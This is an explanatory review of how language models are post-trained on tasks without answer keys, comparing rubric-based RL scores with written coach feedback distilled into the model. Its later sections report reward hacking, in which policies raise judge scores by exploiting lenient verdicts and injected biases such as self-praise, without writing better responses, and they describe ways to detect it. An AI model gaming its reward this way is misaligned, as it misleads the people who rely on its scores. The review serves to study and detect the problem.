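# Written guidance or a single score: training language models on tasks without checkable answers, and the effect on reward hacking

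## What are non-verifiable tasks, and how are models trained on them?

A non-verifiable task, such as writing an essay, giving advice, explaining something or writing fiction, has no answer key or automatic test, so a person or another model has to judge the result. Developers train language models on these tasks with feedback from a second language model. They usually turn that feedback into a single number and train the first model to increase it. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) describes a newer method that keeps the feedback as text and trains the model to respond as if it had read general advice. Comparing the two methods requires a few concepts from reinforcement learning and from a technique called distillation.

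### Tasks with and without an answer key

Both methods belong to post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on a large collection of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes responses to a prompt, something rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the highly rated ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, each response it writes in training a rollout, and the rating the reward. A scalar reward is a single number for a whole response, however long.

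A program can easily rate the answer to a maths problem by comparing it with the known answer and returning 1 or 0. For code, it runs a set of tests. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, attributes much of the recent progress of reasoning models to such rewards, because a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned rating and so allows much longer training. According to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the checker is exact in mathematics and code, but nearly everywhere else it is a proxy for the real goal.

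The opening example in *LLM-as-a-Coach* is a request for a travel guide chapter on fifteen things to know before visiting Morocco. No program can compare the chapter with a correct one. It may be accurate but dull, or vivid but incomplete, and two careful editors could rank the same drafts differently. The paper's sample response calls the country, its food and its culture "amazing" in a single sentence, then gives a lively description of market alleys that smell of saffron and cumin. A rater who gives the response an overall score has to weigh the repetitive sentence against the lively description.

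### Judges, rubrics and coaches

People can rate such responses, but this is slow and expensive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older solution, people compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they would pick. A judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to assess a response, so it needs no such training. Wolfe reports that judges agree with people often enough to be useful, but they tend to favour long responses and their own responses, and they struggle to assess answers to questions they cannot answer themselves.

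A rubric narrows the judge's task. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define it as a structured set of explicit criteria, in natural language, which an evaluator can check independently of one another. Rubrics for training usually apply to one prompt only and give each criterion a weight. One prompt in the Microsoft experiments asks for a disclaimer for a mental wellness app, to let users know that their relationship with the app is not clinical and does not replace professional care. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote this rubric for it:

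| Criterion | Weight | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit disclaimer | 5 | A clear statement that the app does not replace clinical services |
| Caution about professional advice | 5 | Advice to seek professional help for mental health problems |
| Non-clinical nature | 4 | A statement that the relationship between app and client is not clinical |
| Limit on legal liability | 4 | Wording that limits liability by setting out the app's role and scope |
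| Clear language | 3 | Wording that users can understand |
| Pitfall | −2 | Specific treatments or therapies recommended without professional input |

The policy's 195-word response meets most of the rubric's criteria. It describes the app as informational and educational, denies any therapeutic relationship and refers users to a licensed provider.

A judge reads the prompt, the response and the rubric, goes through the criteria in writing, and then gives an integer score from 1 to 10. Suppose it gives this disclaimer a 7. In rubric-based RL, only the 7 affects the policy, and the written analysis is not used. The training algorithm, commonly GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares the 7 with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

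A coach is the same language model with the same rubric and one further instruction, to distil its analysis into general advice for similar tasks. For the disclaimer, it advised putting limitations before capabilities, using standard legal phrases, keeping the tone neutral and plain, and closing with an offer to adapt the text. It also advised the writer to "pair each limitation with a constructive redirect", which means saying where to find what the service does not offer. None of this advice is specific to mental health, and it could also be applied to a tax calculator's disclaimer. Ye and colleagues call such advice experiential knowledge, because the coach draws it from the policy's own responses, and they call the whole method Experiential Learning (EL). The offer to adapt the text is not in the rubric, so a coach's advice can evidently include preferences that nobody wrote into the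 criteria.

### Matching another model's probabilities

GRPO needs a numerical score, and advice is text, so EL uses distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the probabilities of another, the teacher. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, then draws the next token from those probabilities. In the default version of EL, the teacher is a copy of the student from before training, with the coach's advice added to its prompt. The student's prompt contains only the user's request. Text given only to the teacher is called privileged context.

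Suppose the disclaimer so far runs "This app is", and the student gives "designed" a probability of 0.8 and "not" a probability of 0.2. (The numbers are invented, and a real vocabulary may have 150,000 entries.) The teacher, whose prompt includes the advice to put limitations first, gives "designed" 0.3 and "not" 0.7. A common measure of the gap is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the logarithm of the student's probability divided by the teacher's for each token, then averages these values, weighted by the student's probabilities. Here it is 0.53. If training moves the student to 0.5 and 0.5, it drops to 0.09, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly. Because of the weighting, a token adds a lot to the divergence if the student picks it often and the teacher rarely would, but adds little if the student rarely picks it.

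In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text on which the two models are compared, and the teacher supplies probabilities for every token, so the corrections apply to the sort of text the student actually produces. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares RL to playing chess without a coach, where the player learns the result once per game but never which moves decided it. It compares imitating a teacher's finished texts to watching a grandmaster, whose games pass through positions that a beginner seldom reaches. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined on-policy distillation with a teacher that has privileged context, and EL applies that technique to the coach's advice.

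### Reward hacking, judge error and overfitting

A judge's score is a proxy for quality, and RL optimises that proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking, which occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

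Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If the owner rewards only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic earns 1, and a robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen earns 0, although the second has done twice as much good. This reversal cannot happen if the owner rewards both the attic and the bedroom. Leaving something out of a reward can therefore be harmless, but this is rare. They prove that over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, two rewards are safe from reversal only if they rank all policies alike or one of them is constant. The disclaimer rubric has no criterion for telling a user in an acute crisis what to do, so a response that replaced an emergency number with another liability clause could score higher despite being less useful.

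By this standard almost any imperfect judge is hackable, and what matters in practice is whether training actually finds the reversal. Researchers usually speak of reward hacking when the measured reward rises and the quality behind it stays flat or falls. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias and random noise. Hacking, for them, means that training builds up the bias while true quality does not rise. One bias they study is a weakness for self-praise. Against a judge with that weakness, a disclaimer could gain points by announcing how thorough it is. (Models can also earn undeserved rewards through bugs in the training environment, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats as a separate, overlapping category; judge scores are a matter of the reward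 signal itself.)

Judges make mistakes even on responses from models that have never trained against them. These mistakes become reward hacking only when training shifts the policy's responses towards them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with the majority vote of three stronger models, using responses from a policy before its RL training. GPT-4o-mini credited a criterion that the majority rejected in 10.3 per cent of its medical decisions and 19.8 per cent of its scientific ones. The figures for the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B were 4.8 and 5.5 per cent.

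Random error alone would do limited harm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyzes the case where the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise. Under the paper's assumptions about the noise distribution, quality still rises with the score, but more slowly, because selecting for a high score also selects for noise. Such noise therefore doesn't explain why quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton think the most likely cause is that the policy has moved to unfamiliar responses, for which the proxy no longer tracks quality. For example, a reward model may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

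Overfitting differs from reward hacking. A policy overfits when it improves on its training prompts but not on new ones. The judge's scores may be accurate for every training response. For example, the policy may write a better wellness disclaimer without getting better at writing one for a diet app. After reward hacking, the wellness disclaimer is no better, whatever its score. Gao and colleagues note that overfitting can count as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In overfitting, the proxy is the score on a finite sample.

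The two failures need different tests. A test for overfitting keeps the judge and changes the prompts, while a test for hacking has a different judge score the same responses to the same prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues test for hacking with a training judge, whose scores the policy learns from, and stronger reference judges that only check the results. Ye and colleagues use the term reward hacking differently. They apply it to score gains on training prompts that do not transfer to new ones, and they treat a biased judge as a separate source of it. A gap between scores on old and new prompts under one judge could come from overfitting alone, so it would not by itself show that the policy had exploited the judge.

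### The history of overoptimisation

The paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton is also the classic measurement of how a proxy fails under heavy optimisation. Human ratings were too expensive for this purpose, so the three OpenAI researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels and then optimised policies against the proxies. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

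They plotted this against the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, which measures how far training has moved the model. Under RL, the gold score followed the curve *d*(α − β log *d*), where *d* is the square root of that divergence, α sets the early gain and β sets the later loss. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and more data for the proxy also helped. Larger policies gained less from the training, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was almost the same as for smaller ones.

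In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) returned to the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how far a policy should move for a given amount of preference data. In their analysis, the appropriate divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the divergence requires roughly squaring that number. Both papers concern learned reward models that return only a score. A judge with a rubric has far more information to use, but in rubric-based RL the policy still trains on a score.

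EL removes the score from training, but the written guidance comes from a model that reads the same rubric and may make the same mistakes. It is still unclear whether a score or written guidance trains the better model, which produces gains that carry over to new tasks, and which is harder to exploit.

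## What is lost when a judge's assessment becomes one score?

In rubric-based RL, a judge's detailed assessment of a response is reduced to a single number that scales the update to the policy's weights. Some details are lost permanently, but the policy can recover others from more responses or a better reward.

### From rubric to weight update

The policy writes a group of responses to a prompt, often eight or sixteen, and for each response the judge returns a yes-or-no verdict on every criterion in the prompt's rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues combine the verdicts into a reward R:

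R = (Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g)) / Σ |w|

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and g is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The first sum covers the criteria with positive weights, which describe what a response should do. The second covers those with negative weights, which describe faults, so a response earns those points by avoiding them. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is.

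GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage A, the response's distance from the group's average in standard deviations:

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes every token in the response more likely, and a negative one makes them all less likely. For each token, the algorithm multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the policy's new probability to its old one. It ignores any further gain once the ratio has moved a short way from 1, and a KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, so no single batch can change the model very much.

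The rubric for the wellness app's disclaimer has five positive criteria, worth 21 points in total, and a pitfall worth −2. Suppose the policy writes four responses and none recommends a specific treatment, so each earns the 2 points for avoiding the pitfall.

| Response | Positive criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Explicit disclaimer (5), non-clinical nature (4) | 11/23 = 0.48 | −0.86 |
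| B | Caution about professional advice (5), limit on legal liability (4) | 11/23 = 0.48 | −0.86 |
| C | Explicit disclaimer (5), non-clinical nature (4), caution about professional advice (5) | 16/23 = 0.70 | 0.15 |
| D | All five (21) | 23/23 = 1.00 | 1.58 |

The average reward is 0.66 and the standard deviation 0.21. Training pushes the policy strongly towards D, slightly towards C, and away from A and B.

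### One rating for the whole response

The RL baseline in the Microsoft experiments uses the judge's overall rating from 1 to 10 instead of a weighted sum. The judge's only guidance on the scale is that violating several criteria should lower the rating and satisfying all of them should raise it, which leaves room for judgement. The judge can rate A above B because a disclaimer that never states the app's main limitation doesn't serve its purpose, whereas the weighted sum has to treat them alike. But the judge can also weigh the criteria differently from one response to the next, and nobody can check how it combined them.

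In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches, which they call explicit and implicit aggregation. The Scale AI team used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 scientific ones. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, averaging 7.5 criteria per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged sixteen responses to each prompt. For comparison, the team trained other copies of the model using a 1–10 rating without a rubric, a 1–10 rating against the reference answer, or the same four generic criteria for every prompt.

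Implicit aggregation did best overall. Its relative gain over the rating without a rubric was up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA gain is smaller but more convincing, because the test has an answer key, so a judge's preferences can't have inflated the result. The generic criteria did poorly because, according to Gunjal and colleagues, they missed what each prompt specifically required.

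A further experiment, with training and test prompts both from HealthBench, helps to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. A model trained on ratings made with neither scored 23.9 per cent. Adding only a reference answer raised the score to 31.7, a rubric written without a reference answer raised it to 32.0, and a rubric written from one raised it to 35.9. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric variant significantly surpasses the rating against a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. Rubrics written by people scored 34.8, about the same as the best synthetic ones. The weights given to the criteria seem to matter less than which criteria are listed. Removing the importance labels raised the score slightly, from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9.

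In all these runs, the policy received one number per response. The experiments varied the information the judge had when it chose that number, and training with a better-informed judge produced a better model. They did not test whether the policy would learn more from the judge's assessment itself. Their holistic judge was instructed to reply with only a rating, so it had no written assessment to pass on, whereas the judge in the Microsoft baseline did.

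### What the number leaves out

Responses A and B need different corrections. A should refer users to a professional and limit the company's liability. B should state that the app does not replace clinical care and that the relationship is not clinical. Both receive a score of −0.86, which does not indicate which corrections each response needs.

Different sets of verdicts often produce the same score. Six yes-or-no verdicts can combine in 64 ways, but with these weights there are only 22 possible scores. Five of the combinations give 0.48. In four of them, the response meets one five-point criterion and one four-point criterion, as A and B do. In the fifth, the response is clear, limits liability and explains that the relationship is not clinical, but also recommends a specific treatment, which is the one thing the rubric penalises.

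*RELAY* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which adds a rubric-reading teacher to GRPO, describes a similar case from a science test. The question gives a calibration equation for measuring lead in blood and asks for the concentration in a sample. Three trained models all reach the right answer, 1.33 parts per billion. The rubric also requires an explanation of the equation's constant term, which the question doesn't ask for, and only one model explains it to the judge's satisfaction. The other two lose 4 of 25 points for the omission and 1 more under a negative criterion that penalises it again, so they score 0.80. A response that explained the constant but failed the five-point criterion for rearranging the equation would also have scored 0.80, so training on this score would not distinguish a missing explanation from missing algebra.

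A single score doesn't have to contain all of this information, because RL learns from many responses. If disclaimers that state the app's limits tend to score higher than those that don't, training will gradually make such statements more common. In a small group of responses, though, coincidences can easily distort what is learned. The three responses above with an explicit disclaimer have an average advantage of 0.29, against −0.86 for the one without, a gap of 1.15. The same comparison for clear language, a criterion only D meets, gives a gap of 2.10. Clear language has the lowest positive weight in the rubric, yet it is reinforced most strongly, because the only response that had it also had everything else the rubric rewards. More responses would separate the effect of clear language from that of the other criteria, so more sampling can recover part of what the score loses.

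A single score also loses detail within a response. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so A's good statement that the app does not replace clinical services becomes less likely along with the rest of A, and any clumsy sentence in D becomes more likely. In the Morocco chapter, the sentence with three uses of "amazing" and the passage about saffron and cumin would become more or less likely together. Only comparison with many other chapters could show which one helped.

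Sampling more responses helps less when their scores tie. Suppose the policy improves until all its disclaimers meet all five criteria. Every reward is then 1.00, every advantage is zero, and the reward has no further effect, even if one disclaimer comes out clearly better than another in the judge's written analysis. Ye and colleagues expect this to matter most late in training, when many responses have reached the top of the scale. Ties can also occur at the start. Zheng and colleagues found that 10.9 per cent of the groups that an untrained Qwen3-1.7B produced on Gunjal's medical prompts were tied, so they gave no reward gradient. Only a third of those ties were at a score above zero, so the figure mostly reflects prompts on which every response failed and is little evidence of how often good responses tie.

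GRPO also discards the size of a gap between scores when it divides by the standard deviation. If seven of eight responses tie and the eighth scores lower, the eighth always gets an advantage of −2.65, whether it missed a minor point of style or failed every criterion.

### The bandwidth argument

Ye and colleagues describe the loss in terms of bandwidth, the number of bits that feedback on one response can carry. An integer from 1 to 10 carries at most log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. Written advice of 1,024 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 150,000, could carry up to 1,024 × log₂(150,000), or about 17,600 bits. The argument applies to tasks where quality has several dimensions, since a single bit is enough when a task only requires a correct answer, as in mathematics.

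A judge's scores carry little information, even over a whole training run. Ye and colleagues train on 7,500 prompts for three epochs (passes through the data), with eight responses to each prompt. That makes 180,000 scores, which together carry at most about 600,000 bits, or 75 kilobytes.

The figure for the text is much less meaningful, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. It is the most information the text could carry, and it doesn't measure how much useful supervision the advice contains or how closely the advice relates to the improvement the policy needs. They add that the usable information could be substantially smaller, because natural language is redundant and the coach may extract its advice imperfectly. The maximum counts every possible sequence of 1,024 tokens as a separate message, though nearly all of them are gibberish. If a coach wrote the same page of advice about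 every response, the page would contain no information about any particular response.

The rubric is a better basis for comparison. Its six yes-or-no verdicts on a disclaimer carry at most 6 bits. The weighted sum, which has 22 possible values, can preserve at most 4.5 of these, and an integer rating at most 3.3. By this measure, the score loses only a few bits, which a list of the failed criteria would restore. If written feedback has a much larger advantage, it must come from what the coach adds to the verdicts, such as how serious a fault is, where it occurs and what to write instead. Capacity does seem to matter somewhat, since Ye and colleagues found that a coach restricted to ten possible messages, the same capacity as the rating, trained a weaker model than one that wrote freely.

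### The toy experiment

Ye and colleagues studied the effect of rounding feedback in a small experiment that involves no language. The policy is a single probability distribution over 200 tokens, and its task is to match a target distribution that represents the feedback model's preferences. One version learns by RL. Its reward for drawing a token is the token's target probability divided by the highest target probability, rounded to one of a few levels. A KL penalty pulls this version towards giving all tokens the same probability. The other version, a stand-in for EL, directly minimises the reverse KL divergence from the target.

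In the first test, the target separates correct tokens from incorrect ones, and the reward has two levels. Direct matching and RL both end up close to the target. In the second, the target is a smooth curve with two peaks, and the reward has five levels, from 0 to 4. Direct matching reproduces the curve, but RL produces a staircase. Every token with at least 87.5 per cent of the highest target probability gets a reward of 4, and the policy learns to make all these tokens equally likely, even though their target probabilities differ.

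The staircase follows from the mathematics of RL with a KL penalty. If the penalty has strength β and pulls towards a uniform distribution, the best policy gives each token a probability proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the token's reward. Tokens with the same reward therefore have the same probability, so five reward levels allow at most five different probabilities.

Under the same formula, the best policy would match the target exactly if the reward were unrounded and equalled β times the logarithm of the target probability, even though each reward would still be a scalar. The reward in the toy experiment fails because it is coarse and uses a scale that would distort the curve even without rounding. Ye and colleagues say that the experiment does not prove a fundamental limitation of all scalar-reward methods.

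The experiment also favors written feedback, because it compares a rounded signal with perfect advice. The stand-in for EL trains on the target distribution itself, which assumes that the coach's advice contains enough information to specify that distribution. Real advice is less precise, since a coach has to put its preferences into words and a teacher model has to turn those words into probabilities. Advice to keep the tone neutral may raise the probability of a plain word, but it does not determine whether that probability should be 0.3 or 0.4.

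### Finer scores and separate rewards

If rounding causes part of the loss, a finer score should recover that part. Some reward models produce a 16-bit number instead of an integer from 1 to 10. Ye and colleagues argue that such models use only a small part of that range in practice, and that the sparse signal may make the reward easier to exploit. Their experiments include no such model, so they don't test these claims.

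A finer score would break most ties, including the one between A and B, but this helps only if the judge can tell which response is better. Suppose eight disclaimers are equally good and the judge's ratings differ by a hundredth of a point by chance. GRPO divides those differences by their standard deviation, so the advantages are as large as they would be for real differences in quality. Even an accurate fine-grained score would not identify which criterion or sentence was responsible for it.

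Rewarding different kinds of criteria separately deals with part of that problem. Rubrics change from prompt to prompt, so a criterion such as "limit on legal liability" can't serve as a fixed objective throughout training. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) sort all criteria into five classes: accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. They train on one class at a time, switching after each epoch. Within a class, the reward is still a weighted average.

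The disclaimers could instead be scored in two stages, with the criteria grouped in a way invented for this example. The first stage would reward only the explicit disclaimer and the statement that the relationship is not clinical, so A, C and D would score 1 and B would score 0. The second would cover professional advice and legal liability, so B and D would score 1, C would score 0.56 and A would score 0. Training would then push towards what A does well in the first stage and what B does well in the second, whereas the single weighted sum pushed away from both.

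The Amazon-led team tested the idea on HealthBench, with 4,000 prompts for training and 1,000 for evaluation, and with Qwen3-32B as the main judge. Alternating training beat the single weighted sum at all four model sizes:

| Policy | Single weighted sum | Alternating classes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

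The results are averages over five random seeds, and both methods made the same number of updates per epoch. The gains are modest, at 1.1 to 2.6 points out of 100. The paper reports standard errors between 0.08 and 0.18 points, but then gives 1.67 for the largest model. If 1.67 is right, the gain for that model is much less certain.

Lan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the spread of the rewards. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a weighted average of several class rewards varies less than any one of them, unless the classes are perfectly correlated. Across sixteen responses per prompt from Qwen3-4B, the variance was 0.10 for the combined reward and 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate classes. They argue that the smaller spread makes good responses harder to tell from mediocre ones. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so shrinking every gap between rewards by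 the same factor leaves the advantages unchanged. A smaller spread is harmful only if it creates ties or the judge's random errors do not shrink with it. It seems at least as likely that the method works because it stops high scores on easy criteria from making up for low scores on hard ones, an explanation Lan and colleagues also suggest.

The order of the classes matters too. With Qwen3-4B, five randomly chosen orders gave an average score of 0.712. A search then chose the order by training briefly on every class before each epoch and continuing with the class that led to the best score. Using 30 per cent of the data for the search raised the final score to 0.746 and made training take about 30 per cent longer. Each class still received three of the fifteen epochs, so only the order had changed. This improvement was larger than the difference between the single weighted sum and the average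 for random orders, which suggests that a substantial part of the method's possible gain comes from scheduling.

Alternating rewards restore some information about which kind of criterion a response failed. But at every stage, the policy still receives one number per response, and every token gets the same advantage. Ties may become more frequent, because when a class has only one criterion for a prompt, the reward can take only two values.

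## How do models exploit a judge's scores?

A policy can raise its score without writing better responses if the judge credits criteria that the responses don't meet, or if the judge applies the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves out faults that a reader would mind. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments at Scale AI to tell these causes apart, because a better judge could correct the first but would do little about the second.

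They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 scientific ones, each with its own rubric. In each domain they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept all other settings the same. Their reference judges were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, frontier models from different companies.

The reference judges checked for judge errors by assessing the same responses against the same rubrics as the training judge. They checked for gaps in the rubrics by comparing responses from the trained and untrained models without access to a rubric.

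### Credits that the reference judges reject

Every 25 training steps, the team had the policy answer 300 test prompts and looked for newly credited criteria, which the training judge credited at this checkpoint but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three reference judges reject, with each criterion counted by its weight:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits rejected by all three reference judges / weight of all new credits

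Suppose the training judge newly credits a wellness disclaimer for cautioning users about professional advice (weight 5) and limiting legal liability (weight 4). If all three reference judges find no limit on liability in the text, the rate is 4/(5 + 4), or 44 per cent. If only two of them find no such limit, the rate is zero.

Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. When the team repeated the medical run under the weak judge with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points. *Judging the Judges* (2026) likewise reports that changing the judge changes the trained policy even when the rubric stays the same.

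The rise is better evidence of hacking than the starting level. GPT-4o-mini's false-credit rate in medicine is about 10 per cent, and an untrained policy meets only about 30 per cent of the criteria, so roughly a third of the judge's credits are wrong before training begins. The rising rate is also a share, so it can increase either because false credits become more common or because real improvements become rarer.

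Both seem to have happened in the weak medical run. The training judge's score kept rising, while the reward computed from the reference judges' verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The policy therefore kept most of its real improvement on the rubric, but training after step 250 added nothing to it.

The results were similar on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The weakly judged policy improved from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then declined to 0.277 by step 450. The paper's text gives this loss as 25 per cent of the earlier gain, but its table of scores implies about 19 per cent. The strongly judged policy reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that score. Each of these comparisons uses only one training run per setting, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

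The reference judges are also imperfect. Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each domain, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and failures equal weight. The three reference judges scored between 79 and 81 out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80 in both domains, so it agreed with the experts about as well as they did. Some of the 15 to 28 per cent of its new credits that the reference judges rejected may therefore have been correct. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, which seems only slightly worse, even though its errors came to account for most of the new credits.

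### Three kinds of judge error

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on noisy rewards, reports that rubric judges err mostly by giving undeserved credit. A policy can exploit these errors because RL reinforces whatever earns credit. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 undeserved credits from their four runs, had GPT-5.4 describe in a sentence why the judge was wrong in each case, and sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size.

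One criterion from the medical rubrics illustrates all three. It requires the response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (thinner blood). The responses below are invented.

| Error | Share of cases | A response that a lenient judge might credit |
|---|---|---|
| Compound criterion met in part | 36.0% | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass", with no mention of hemodilution |
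| Implied content taken as stated | 34.6% | "Mild anaemia is normal because the blood is diluted", which leaves the comparison of plasma and red cells to the reader |
| Loose topical matching | 29.4% | "The heart pumps more blood during pregnancy", which is on the topic but makes a different claim |

The judge made the first error despite an instruction to credit a criterion with several parts only if the response met all of them. It also had to explain each verdict before giving it, but this didn't prevent the error either.

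GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three kinds of error were nearly the same for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these errors are basic limits of checking text against a rubric, and that training produces more of the same errors instead of new kinds. The evidence for this is weaker than the counts suggest, because two models from the GPT-5.4 family described and sorted the errors, and the descriptions had to leave out subject matter, which would tend to make different errors look alike.

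### Which biases a policy finds

In ordinary training, a judge has many biases at once and nobody knows the true quality of a response, so it is difficult to say which bias the policy exploited or when it started. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by adding a bias of their own to the reward, in line with their model of a score as quality plus bias plus noise:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

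The ordinary judge scores the response against the rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge checks only for one chosen feature and gives a bonus of 1 if it is present and 0 if not. The researchers can then track the score and the bonus separately. When they checked the ordinary judge's scores by hand at 24 training steps, the average difference was 0.095.

Wang and colleagues tested four features: particular words or phrases, a warm closing tone, self-praise, and a rigid three-part format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus for the feature while the ordinary judge's score stalled or fell. They defined the start of hacking as the step by which the gap between the two scores and the feature's frequency among top-scoring responses had each passed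 a threshold. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

| Rewarded feature | Training data | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular phrases | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Three-part format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
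| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio is calculated from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is the odds that a good response has the feature divided by the odds that a poor response has it. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both. Self-praise was much rarer in good responses than in poor ones, and the policy took far longer to exploit it. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often accompanies good work, training reinforces the two together, so the feature spreads before it is an obvious shortcut. The order within each dataset fits this explanation exactly, but each dataset has only three runs.

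The policy did not learn to exploit the bonus for a warm tone on VerInstruct or for a three-part format on HealthBench. The researchers think these features were too rare in the policy's responses for it to discover the bonus in the time available. A policy can only learn from rewards it has received, so a bias can remain harmless for hundreds of steps before the policy starts to exploit it.

Once hacking started, the feature usually spread quickly, becoming at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps. The three-part format spread much more slowly. When asked directly to produce it, Qwen3-4B succeeded only 66 per cent of the time, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other features. Doubling the bonus to 1.0 made hacking start earlier but did not make the format spread faster, which suggests that the policy's ability to produce the format limited how fast it spread.

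The policies that learned to earn these bonuses performed worse on their main task. Training without an added bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. This decline often did not appear on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark on which a judge compares pairs of responses. The policy that had learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5 there, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without an added bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge shares some of the preferences that the hacked policies had learned to satisfy.

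The injected biases are simpler than natural ones. Each adds a fixed bonus equal to half the ordinary judge's scale, and only one is present at a time. The experiments show how a policy can find and amplify a bias, but they do not estimate how often this happens with an ordinary judge.

### Detecting exploitation during training

A developer who trains against one judge may not be able to afford to have three frontier models check every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the self-internalization gap, a measure that needs no other model. It compares the probability the policy assigns to the same text with and without the rubric in its prompt.

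At each checkpoint, the policy first writes responses with the rubric in front of it, ten for each of 300 prompts. It then assigns probabilities to every token of those responses twice, once with the rubric and once with only the user's request:

gap = average per token of [log p(token without the rubric) − log p(token with the rubric)]

If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is log 0.4 − log 0.5, or −0.22. On average the gap cannot be above zero. As it approaches zero, the policy without the rubric becomes more likely to write what it would write with it. The gap estimates the negative of a KL divergence. Here the policy writes the text with the rubric in its context, whereas in on-policy distillation the student writes it without the privileged context.

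This can indicate when to stop training because responses written with the rubric stay good even when the training reward becomes unreliable. In the weak medical run, the reference judges scored these responses between 0.75 and 0.83 at every checkpoint, while the policy without the rubric never scored above 0.38. The policy with the rubric is therefore a fairly stable target. The policy without it moves towards that target while training teaches it to meet the criteria, then stops or moves away when training starts to reward responses that only appear to meet them.

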